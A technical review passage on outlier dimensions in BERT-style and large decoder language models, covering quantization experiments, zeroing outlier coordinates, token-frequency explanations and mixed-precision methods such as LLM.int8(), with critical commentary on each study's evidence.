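Much of the evidence on BERT's outliers comes from quantization, which rounds values as well as clipping them. In 2021, Bondarenko and colleagues quantized BERT-base to 8 bits without retraining it and tested it on eight GLUE tasks. The table shows the average score and the scores on three of the tasks. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%.

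| Quantized to 8 bits | Average | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.06 | 93.12 | 84.91 | 91.58 |
| Weights | 83.23 | 92.55 | 84.58 | 91.43 |
| Activations | 70.25 | 92.43 | 52.80 | 52.44 |
| Weights and activations | 71.03 | 92.55 | 50.31 | 52.32 |

Quantizing the weights does not lower the average score, so the loss comes from quantizing the activations. The loss varies widely between tasks. The score drops by less than a point on SST-2 but falls almost to chance on QNLI.

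### Which activations cause the loss

To find which activations caused the drop in scores, the team kept the weights in full precision, quantized all the activations, and then exempted one kind at a time. They set each quantization range from a single text instead of using the best method for each task, and the starting scores were lower than in the first table (on MNLI, for example, 42.67 instead of 52.80). In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

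| Activations at 8 bits | QNLI | MNLI | STS-B | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58 | 84.91 | 89.09 | 70.40 |
| All | 50.74 | 42.67 | 62.64 | 48.74 |
| All except the softmax output | 50.23 | 50.35 | 72.83 | 49.46 |
| All except the residual sum after the feed-forward network | 89.73 | 82.56 | 81.57 | 67.15 |
| All except that sum in layers 10 and 11 | 88.03 | 81.24 | 79.40 | 63.90 |

In BERT, the residual sum is the feed-forward network's input plus its output, just before the next LayerNorm. Exempting this sum from quantization recovered 39 points on QNLI, and layers 10 and 11 alone accounted for 37 of them. Exempting the softmax input, the softmax output, the attention output or the sum of the embeddings left QNLI accuracy below 52%.

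The team then looked at layer 11 in full precision. The feed-forward network's input had a narrow range, but its output had strong outliers, at the same few coordinates in all ten texts they plotted. A quantizer for their sum has to use one range for both, so it either rounds the ordinary values coarsely or clips the outliers. They found similar outliers in the other layers of BERT-base, and in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two smaller related models.

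### More bits or more ranges

One remedy is mixed precision, which gives the most sensitive activations more bits than the rest. Keeping the residual sum in 16 bits and everything else in 8 raised the QNLI score from 51.73 to 88.38. Using 16 bits for the feed-forward network's input and output as well raised it to 90.41. The final version used 16 bits for 36 of the model's 161 activation quantizers and averaged 82.43 over the eight tasks, 0.6 points below full precision.

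The other remedy keeps 8 bits everywhere but divides the 768 coordinates into groups, each with its own step size. The team measured each coordinate's range on sample texts, sorted the coordinates by range and split the list into groups of equal size, so that all the outlier dimensions fell into the same group.

| Groups | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole tensor) | 45.60 | 51.73 |
| 3, unsorted | 76.43 | 80.74 |
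| 3, sorted | 80.64 | 91.07 |
| 768 (one per coordinate) | 80.97 | 90.66 |

Sorting the coordinates into three groups, each with its own step size, works about as well as using a separate step size for every coordinate. The outliers still get only 8 bits and a coarse grid, so they evidently don't need extra precision. The damage comes from making ordinary coordinates share the outliers' grid.

### The separator token

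Bondarenko and colleagues also investigated why BERT has these outliers. The largest values tended to occur on the separator token. In one attention head in layer 11, most tokens attended to the separators, and only a few coordinates of the queries and keys determined this. Earlier researchers had suggested that a head attends to the separator when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so that it changes little. The team therefore hypothesized that attending to the separator helps the model and that the outliers make this easier.

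They illustrated this with one head and one text, and did not remove the outliers to see whether the attention pattern changed. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), a later paper from the same group, develops the idea and attributes the outliers to attention heads that learn not to update the residual stream.

### A reproduction in 2026

Kaliaperumal (2026) repeated part of this work on BERT-base in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*. This small single-author study used one task, QNLI, and one random seed. The table compares its accuracies with the original ones.

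| QNLI | Bondarenko and colleagues | Kaliaperumal |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 91.58 | 89.66 |
| Weights and activations at 8 bits | 52.32 | 54.33 |
| Mixed precision | 90.41 | 89.42 |
| Three groups, reordered | 91.07 | 66.12 |
| Clipping at the 99.9th percentile | – | 50.54 |

Accuracy does collapse at 8 bits and recover with mixed precision. But Kaliaperumal's mixed-precision version also keeps the attention block's output projection in 16 bits, so the recovery can't be attributed to the feed-forward part alone. The quantized models ran no faster than the original, and their files were no smaller, at about 418 MB. The study therefore measures how 8-bit rounding affects accuracy, not the benefits of compression.

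Grouping worked much less well than in the original. Accuracy was 49.46% with two groups, 66.12% with three and 86.18% with four. Kaliaperumal concludes that the groups must be small enough to isolate the dominant coordinates, but also describes a reordering that spreads the outliers across the groups, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues collected them in one. If the code works as described, several groups contain outliers, which could explain the weak result with three.

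Kaliaperumal also ran 64 texts through the full-precision model to measure how the distribution of activations changes with depth. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. The last row shows the share of the sum of squared activations that comes from the top 1% of coordinates, about eight of the 768.

| | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
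|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean variance | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Kurtosis | 9 | 14 | 41 | 73 | 135 | 271 |
| Share of top 1% | 15% | 21% | 29% | 37% | 49% | 55% |

The tails are heaviest in layers 10 and 11, the same two layers that caused most of the loss in the 2021 test. Kaliaperumal attributes this to quantization errors adding up along the residual stream. However, the derivation leaves out LayerNorm, which rescales BERT's stream after every addition, so the errors need not simply add up.

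### Clipping at a percentile

Percentile clipping sets the quantizer's limit so that a chosen share of the sample values falls within it. At the 99.9th percentile, the quantizer clips the largest 0.1% of them. Kaliaperumal tried the 99th, 99.5th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles, and accuracy was about 50.54% each time.

That number and the 49.46% for two groups add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model answered "yes" to every question and the other "no". The quantized models had probably stopped responding to their input, so the four thresholds can't be ranked. Kaliaperumal infers that the outliers carry meaningful information, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because accuracy was only 54.33% even before any percentile clipping, and the study did not clip the model in full precision.

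Percentile clipping has worked elsewhere. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) reports an 8-bit test of BERT-large on SQuAD, where the model answers a question by marking a passage of text. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Range of the activation quantizers | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 91.01 |
| Full range | 85.92 |
| 99.9th percentile | 26.18 |
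| 99.99th percentile | 89.59 |
| 99.999th percentile | 90.20 |
| 99.9999th percentile | 90.10 |

Clipping one value in 100,000 is better than clipping nothing, but clipping one in 1,000 ruins the model. The width of BERT-large may explain why. Its vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so a single coordinate that is large on every token makes up 0.098% of the tensor. Clipping 0.1% of the values can therefore affect an entire outlier dimension, while clipping 0.01% affects only about a tenth of it.

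Wei and colleagues also used percentile clipping as a baseline at 6 bits, choosing the best of three thresholds for each task. It raised RoBERTa's QNLI score from 62.13 with the full range to 77.16. BERT reached 79.37 on the same task, far above Kaliaperumal's result at 8 bits. That result therefore doesn't show that percentile clipping fails on BERT in general.

### Restoring one kind of output at a time

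Wei and colleagues also searched for the sensitive outputs by quantizing everything to 6 bits over the full range, then restoring one kind of output to full precision in all layers. In QQP, the only new task in the table, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The last column gives the best score from restoring the queries, keys, values, attention weights or weighted averages.

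| Model and task | Full precision | LayerNorm after attention | GELU | LayerNorm after feed-forward | Best output within attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 87.75 | 83.09 | 34.31 | 31.86 | 32.60 |
| BERT, QQP | 90.91 | 88.93 | 74.25 | 70.01 | 69.25 |
| BERT, STS-B | 89.70 | 84.10 | 79.60 | 53.68 | 58.20 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.75 | 66.93 | 60.50 | 53.82 | 36.08 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.68 | 84.55 | 69.71 | 76.66 | 65.77 |
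| RoBERTa, QQP | 91.60 | 87.80 | 84.28 | 80.89 | 76.41 |

Restoring the LayerNorm after attention helps most in all six cases. The difference is largest for BERT on MRPC, where restoring this LayerNorm brings accuracy back to 83.09%, while restoring GELU gives 34.31%. A model that labeled every pair "not a paraphrase" would get only 11 fewer pairs right than the model with GELU restored.

The second most important output varies with the model and the task. For BERT on STS-B, restoring the GELU output works nearly as well as restoring the output of the LayerNorm after attention. For RoBERTa on QNLI, the output of the LayerNorm after the feed-forward network comes second. On MNLI, restoring any single output still leaves RoBERTa more than 20 points below full precision, so at least two kinds of output must contribute to the drop.

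A low score in this test doesn't prove that an output is safe to quantize. When GELU was restored on MRPC, the LayerNorm outputs were still at 6 bits, which alone could ruin the model. With the LayerNorm after attention restored instead and GELU still at 6 bits, BERT scored less than 5 points below full precision, which is better evidence that 6-bit GELU outputs do little harm on MRPC.

The results also depend on where the quantizers are placed. With 8 bits and the full range, Wei and colleagues' BERT scored 90.76% on QNLI, while Bondarenko and colleagues' scored 52.32%. Wei and colleagues quantized the LayerNorm outputs but not the residual sums before them, which Bondarenko and colleagues had found to be the main problem. When Wei and colleagues switched to Bondarenko and colleagues' placement, the score of their own 6-bit method dropped from 89.82 to 85.36.

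*Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* quantized BERT-large one layer at a time, covering only the inputs to matrix multiplications and similar operations, and found no layer that was unusually sensitive. To raise F1 from 85.92 to 90.41, the researchers had to return 141 of the 244 quantized layers to full precision.

### Rounding error and clipping error

These tests are only indirect evidence about the outliers. A large gain from restoring an output shows that the model can't tolerate the quantization error there, but not whether that error came from rounding or clipping. Most of these tests used the full range seen in sample texts, so they clipped very little, leaving the outliers almost intact but damaging the ordinary values.

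The size of the error also doesn't predict the harm it does. For RoBERTa on QNLI, Wei and colleagues compared each 6-bit output with its original by cosine similarity. The worst GELU output scored 90.08%, while every LayerNorm output after attention scored at least 97.00%. Yet restoring the LayerNorm outputs gained 22 points, and restoring the GELU outputs gained only 8. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values, so it can stay high even when a quantizer rounds most of the small ones to zero.

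An activation can be sensitive to 6-bit quantization even when the model does not need its largest values at full size. RoBERTa's GELU outputs reach about 100, so a 6-bit quantizer that covers the full range has steps about 1.6 wide and rounds everything below 0.8 to zero. Restoring these outputs to full precision improves the score, but clipping them at 10 in the full-precision sweep on the same task had not lowered it. The large values did harm by widening the quantizer's steps. BERT's LayerNorm output after attention is also sensitive to 6-bit rounding, but the model does need its large values, because clipping them at −35 in full precision lowered the QNLI score by more than 6 points.

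## Switching off two dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* tested how BERT-base performs without two outlier dimensions by setting those two of its 768 coordinates to zero in the output of every layer. Clipping and quantization don't show this, because clipping only shrinks an outlier and quantization mostly harms the values around it.

### Finding and disabling the dimensions

The team looked for outliers in the weights rather than the activations. They examined the gain and offset of the LayerNorm that ends each BERT layer, after the feed-forward network. A coordinate counts as an outlier dimension if its gain and offset both lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, only coordinates 308 and 381 qualify. The team loosened the rule for two other models, to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for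 RoBERTa.

The rule requires an unusual gain, but not necessarily a large one. The gain at coordinate 308 is below average in layers 1 to 7, about twice the average in layers 9 to 11, and below average again in layer 12. The gain at coordinate 381 is below average in every layer and falls to 0.185 in layer 11, where the mean is 0.817. Yet its outputs are visibly large in layers 7 to 10. The gain therefore amplifies 308 in layers 9 to 11, but 381 must already be extreme before the gain shrinks it.

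The team disabled a dimension by setting its gain and offset to zero in all twelve layers, so each layer outputs 0 at that coordinate for every token. Disabling two dimensions changes 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. The LayerNorm after attention keeps its own gain and offset, so the coordinate can become nonzero again within each layer before the layer's output is set to zero there. In preliminary tests, zeroing the matching weights in the input embeddings or the linear layers made no significant difference.

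### The effect on predicting hidden words

BERT is pretrained to fill in randomly hidden words. The team hid 15% of the tokens in WikiText passages and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen dimensions and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Worst one off | All off | Random dimensions off |
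|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct token, and 4.53 to about 1%. For RoBERTa, this probability drops from about 14% to 0.04%. In a sentence praising a film's blend of comedy, action and horror, the full RoBERTa correctly filled in the missing word "action", but without its two outlier dimensions it predicted "dinner".

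The damage also depends on how many layers the team changed. Disabling both dimensions in layer 1 alone gave a loss of 2.33, and disabling them in layer 12 alone gave 2.40. Disabling them in the last six layers gave 2.87, and disabling them in the first six as well raised the loss to 4.53. The early layers therefore account for much of the damage when the later ones are also changed, but the team did not test the first six alone.

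Other models were less sensitive. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss of ELECTRA, another BERT-like encoder, from 4.8 to 8.1 and that of XLNet, which predicts words in varying orders, from 5.2 to 8.4. In GPT-2 large, a pre-norm decoder, the team zeroed weights in the last matrix of each feed-forward network. Doing this for one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing it for six multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. The team chose the dimensions in these models by how much damage disabling them did, so the results show that sensitive dimensions exist but not whether the rule for BERT would find them.

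### The effect on fine-tuned models

The team then fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks. For the first three columns of changes below, they disabled the dimensions after fine-tuning. For the last column, they disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning.

| Task | Full model | 308 off | 381 off | Both off | Both off before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
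| MNLI | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| MRPC | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| QQP | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| RTE | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |

Disabling two random dimensions after fine-tuning changed no score by more than 1.1 points. Of the two outlier dimensions, 308 has a large effect on rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B) and little on judging grammar (CoLA), while the reverse is true of 381. On SST-2, the film-review task, disabling each outlier separately lowered the score by a total of 4 points, but disabling both together lowered it by 20.8. One possible reason is that each dimension can partly make up for the loss of the other.

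Each figure comes from one fine-tuning run. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment with five runs per task in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). With both dimensions disabled, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4 (standard deviation 3.3), which is close to the original result. The STS-B score fell from 89.0 to 35.7, but the standard deviation was 15.3, so the original drop of 44.1 points is only a rough estimate. In RoBERTa, disabling dimensions 77 and 588 reduced QNLI accuracy from 92.7 to 50.6, which is no better than guessing.

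### Learning the task without the dimensions

When the team disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task and about 1.5 on average (the paper's text gives 1.1). Some of this is noise. On RTE, which has only 277 test questions, disabling 308 alone lowered the score by 5.1 points and disabling 381 alone raised it by 4.0. Disabling ten random dimensions before fine-tuning changed scores by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, so disabling the outliers still seems to hurt slightly. Puccetti and colleagues slightly overstate the recovery when they describe it as complete.

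The paper does not say whether the zeroed parameters stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so the model might have recovered by relearning them, but this is very unlikely to explain the results on the small tasks. STS-B has about 5,700 training pairs, so four passes in batches of 64 take about 360 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00005, with the Adam optimizer usually used for BERT, each parameter could move by only about 0.02, far less than a typical gain of 0.8. BERT therefore learned STS-B with both coordinates still close to zero and lost 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when they were zeroed after fine-tuning.

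A fine-tuned model's weights rely on the two dimensions because they were trained with those large values present and can't adjust when the values are removed. The task doesn't require the dimensions, because fine-tuning can adapt all the other weights if those dimensions are always zero. A drop in performance after zeroing a dimension therefore shows how much a particular set of weights relies on it, not that it holds information the model can't represent elsewhere.

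GLUE is a lenient test of recovery, however. *BERT Busters* points out that even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well through fine-tuning alone. A harder test would disable the dimensions and then continue pretraining to see whether the loss on hidden words returns to 2.30, but the paper does not report one.

Fine-tuning can also put information about the task into dimensions that are already large. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five tasks, then classified each text by applying a threshold to a single dimension. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. In GPT-2, the highest-variance dimension alone gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. In BERT it gave 69.4%, compared with 83.6%, but BERT's fifth-largest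 outlier did almost as well as the full model on QNLI. A fine-tuned model may therefore depend on an outlier dimension partly because fine-tuning put task information there.

### Why size does not identify the damaging dimensions

Engineers often shrink models by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, and BERT tolerates a good deal of it. According to *BERT Busters*, pruning studies missed the outlier effect because they never removed the same coordinate from every layer. To test whether position matters, the paper compares removing the two outlier dimensions with removing the largest parameters anywhere in the output LayerNorms. Each row below removes the same number of gains and offsets.

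| Parameters set to zero in BERT-base | 12 pairs | 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest gains, with their offsets | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest offsets, with their gains | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 308 alone, then 308 and 381 | 3.32 | 4.53 |

Removing the largest gains does much less damage than removing the two outlier dimensions. Removing the largest offsets is a less clean comparison because it removes part of the same two dimensions. In eight of the twelve layers, the largest offset belongs to dimension 308 or 381.

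Puccetti and colleagues found that some dimensions with extreme parameters throughout the network did little harm when disabled, so they added a test of damage to the definition of an outlier dimension. Disabling an outlier dimension must now also reduce accuracy on MNLI at least five times as much as disabling an ordinary dimension. This makes the definition more useful for finding sensitive dimensions, but the damage is not evidence that outlier dimensions matter in general, because the definition requires it.

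Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same mismatch in activations. In the last layer of XLNet, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. In layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate contributes over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The researchers zeroed one coordinate in one layer at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the coordinates that dominated similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

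Zeroing outlier coordinates can even help when a task uses the vectors directly. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* used cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Zeroing the outlier coordinates raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa.

### The link to token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues proposed that outlier dimensions arise because some tokens are far more common than others in the pretraining text. They fed WikiText to BERT-base and compared each token's frequency with the size of its activation in dimensions 308 and 381. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers and was much weaker for randomly chosen dimensions.

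Dimension 381 correlates most strongly with token frequency in layers 4 to 6, in the middle of the network, and disabling it in a single layer also does the most harm there. Dimension 308 correlates strongly with frequency in the early layers, but disabling it does more harm toward the last layers. The frequency account therefore fits 381 well but does not explain why 308 matters in layers where its correlation with frequency is weak. RoBERTa has a similar pair, with 588 resembling 381 and 77 resembling 308.

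With the outliers disabled, BERT also predicted common tokens more often and rare tokens less often across 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. In a plot of layer 10's attention for one text, vertical stripes showed that most tokens attended to the same few. Zeroing both dimensions removed the stripes, which supports Bondarenko and colleagues' suggestion that outliers help BERT attend to the separator token. Across 1,500 longer texts, tokens with large values in the two dimensions also tended to receive more attention, though the relation was weak or negative in the first and last layers.

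To test whether frequency causes the outliers, the team pretrained BERT-medium three times from the same starting weights. The first model's training text had a separator after every sentence. The second model's text had one only at the end of each 256-token block, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third model's text had a separator after every sentence, but random rare words replaced many of the common ones. The team then fine-tuned each model on MNLI and disabled the dimension whose removal hurt performance most.

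| Pretraining text | Full model | Worst outlier off | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Separator once per block | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Common words partly replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

Making word frequencies more even nearly removed the effect, but it also filled the text with random words and produced a worse model. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the smaller drop. Making separators, a very common token, ten times rarer made the worst outlier more damaging, which is harder to reconcile with the frequency account. The team suggests that this model had only one harmful outlier and so relied on it more. With one model per condition, the difference could also be chance.

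*Positional Artefacts* proposes another cause, the vectors that encode each token's position. In its experiment, a RoBERTa model pretrained without these vectors had no outliers, but its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. *BERT Busters* replies that in BERT's input layer, only the LayerNorm, not the position vectors, has an extreme value at coordinate 308. Both retraining experiments have the same weakness, since the change that removed the outliers also made the model worse. Puccetti and colleagues think both frequency and position may play a role.

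Results from non-language models are mixed. Disabling two dimensions in a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 categories but barely changed it on a task with ten. The team found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and attributed this to their small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. But the Vision Transformer takes image patches as input and has no vocabulary, so unequal word frequencies cannot explain its outliers.

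### How the dependence grows during pretraining

In a BERT-medium model pretrained for *BERT Busters*, the outlying gain and offset emerged after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall. Puccetti and colleagues note that the learning rate also finished its initial increase then, so the timing alone is weak evidence about the cause.

Researchers took saved checkpoints of a BERT-base model that Google had trained for two million steps, fine-tuned each on MNLI, and then disabled its outlier dimensions, 218 and 674. Disabling 218 did little harm before step 80,000. After that the damage grew until about one million steps, then shrank slowly and varied widely between checkpoints. Disabling 674 alone did not show the same early effect, although that dimension also met the size criterion.

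### Testing the frequency account on decoder models

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, tested the link to frequency in eight decoder models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They studied the last layer, where activations directly affect the next-token prediction. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median size over 50,000 texts was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. The table shows three models before and after the team set these dimensions to zero.

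| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers off | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Qwen-14B | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Removing the outliers made Pythia predict common words less often and a wider range of words, the opposite of the effect in BERT. When the team kept only the 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" 15,272 times out of 50,000.

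Pythia's outliers act almost like a constant bonus added to the scores of common words. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last layer's activations by that token's output weights and adding up the results. In contexts where Pythia correctly continued with "States", its outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the", so the remaining dimensions had to give "States" a larger total. The preference for common words appeared before most of the outliers. At step 500 of training, Pythia already predicted common words too often but had only one outlier dimension, and zeroing it did not affect accuracy. By steps 3,000 to 4,000 it had 22 to 38, and zeroing them became more harmful as training continued.

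Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In OPT and Gemma, zeroing the outliers barely affected accuracy, and in StableLM it reduced accuracy and made the predictions less varied. The opposite results for BERT and Pythia need not conflict. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed dimensions throughout BERT, which also disrupted its processing of the text, and a badly disrupted model may predict common words by default. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last step before the prediction.

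Token frequency does not explain the massive activations at the start of a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues put each of LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens in first position, and 31,887 of them, both common and rare, produced a massive activation.

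## Outlier dimensions in larger language models

BERT-base, the model used in most of the zeroing experiments so far, has 110 million parameters. Larger models had more outlier dimensions, in more of their layers, and several research groups concluded that size itself caused them. Much of the evidence came from Dettmers and colleagues, who compared ten decoder models ranging from 117 million to 13 billion parameters.

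### How the outliers spread

Four of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, five were Meta models trained in its Fairseq software, and one was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. The table shows which dimensions passed the team's test (a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and on 6% of tokens). The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier. Ordinary coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

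| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
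| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

In the smallest model, the one outlier dimension barely passes the test, while in the two largest models outliers occur in every layer. A text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, all in the same six dimensions. These values are still much smaller than massive activations, which in LLaMA-2 occur in different dimensions from the outliers.

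Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the two models on either side of it come from different organizations, which used different software. Among Meta's models, the share of affected layers rises from 52% at 2.7 billion parameters to 100% at 6.7 billion. There is no model between those sizes to show how abrupt the change is. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also has more affected layers than the 2.7-billion one.

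The increase looked gradual when the team plotted it against perplexity instead of size, and the number of outlier dimensions never fell as perplexity improved. The team therefore suggested that the increase depends on size and on other factors that improve a model, such as the amount and quality of its training data.

### Setting the dimensions to zero

In one test, the team set the outlier dimensions to zero in the input to one layer's attention block, recorded the largest attention weight, and then passed the original values on so that errors could not build up from layer to layer. The largest weight fell from about 40% on average to about 20%. In a second test, they let the altered values flow through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600–1,000%. Zeroing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by 0.1% and lowered the largest attention weight by at most 0.3%.

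Without the outliers, then, attention spreads more evenly over the tokens. This matches what Puccetti and colleagues saw in BERT, where zeroing two dimensions removed the vertical stripes from a plot of attention.

The effect on attention occurs even when the outliers have not spread to every layer. In the smallest GPT-2, which has a single outlier dimension, the largest attention weight fell from 45% to 19%, while in the 13-billion-parameter model it fell from 37% to 16%. The drop was largest in GPT-J (55% to 10%) and smallest in Meta's 125-million-parameter model (32% to 24%). The paper does not report the rise in perplexity separately for each model, so it doesn't show whether larger models depend more on their outliers overall.

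Zeroing is an especially harsh test because nearly all the outliers take values of only one sign. In the 13-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the most common outlier's values are −45 or lower, so zero is far from the values the later weights were trained on. The team did not try replacing the values with their mean, which would be a gentler test. If they zeroed the dimensions before normalization, some of the harm could also come from changing the divisor, since outlier dimensions may serve to rescale the other coordinates.

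### Keeping the outliers in 16 bits

The goal was to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic. The team started with a quantizer that covers the full range of values without clipping and uses a separate step size for each token and each column of the weight matrix. A separate step size per token would be enough if only a few tokens had outliers, but an outlier dimension affects most tokens. So a −60 would still make the quantizer round a token's ordinary 0.2 to zero, as in the earlier example.

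Mixed-precision decomposition, the core of *LLM.int8()*, splits each matrix multiplication in two:

1. Find the set $O$ of dimensions in which any token has a magnitude of 6 or more.
2. Take these columns out of the activations, along with the matching rows of the weight matrix, and multiply them in 16 bits.
3. Quantize everything else to 8 bits and multiply it in integer arithmetic.
4. Convert the integer result back to ordinary numbers and add the two parts.

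For token $t$ and output $i$, this gives

$$Y_{t,i} \approx \sum_{j\in O} X_{t,j}W_{j,i} \;+\; s_t\,r_i\sum_{j\notin O}\hat X_{t,j}\hat W_{j,i}$$

where $\hat X$ and $\hat W$ are the 8-bit integers, $s_t$ is the token's step size and $r_i$ is the weight column's. If the largest remaining value is 3.5, the token's step shrinks to about 0.028, and 0.2 becomes 0.19 instead of zero.

The table shows perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, for Meta's five models.

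| | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one step size per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, one per token and weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier dimensions in 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Keeping about 0.1% of the dimensions in 16 bits removes nearly all the degradation. Without this, the 13-billion-parameter model becomes worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. With a separate step size for each token and each weight column, perplexity rises by 40% in the smallest model, by 4–6% in the three middle ones and by 32% in the largest, so the degradation does not grow steadily with size.

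The method roughly halves memory use. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, fits on three 80 GB graphics processors, where it takes 247 milliseconds to generate a token. The 16-bit version takes 239 milliseconds on eight processors. The two-part multiplication is slow for small matrices. In a benchmark of one feed-forward matrix, it was slower than 16-bit arithmetic at the size used in a 6.7-billion-parameter model, but 1.81 times as fast at the size used in a 175-billion-parameter model.

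The experiments by Dettmers and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that even tiny errors in the outlier dimensions do great harm. Decomposition gives the outliers more precision, but it also stops them from widening the quantization steps for the other values, and either change could explain the recovery. Bondarenko and colleagues had recovered nearly all of BERT's lost accuracy by using separate step sizes, with the outliers still in 8 bits. The zeroing test shows that the outliers must be present, but it replaces values such as −58 with 0, so it doesn't show the effect of tiny errors.

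### Size or training choices

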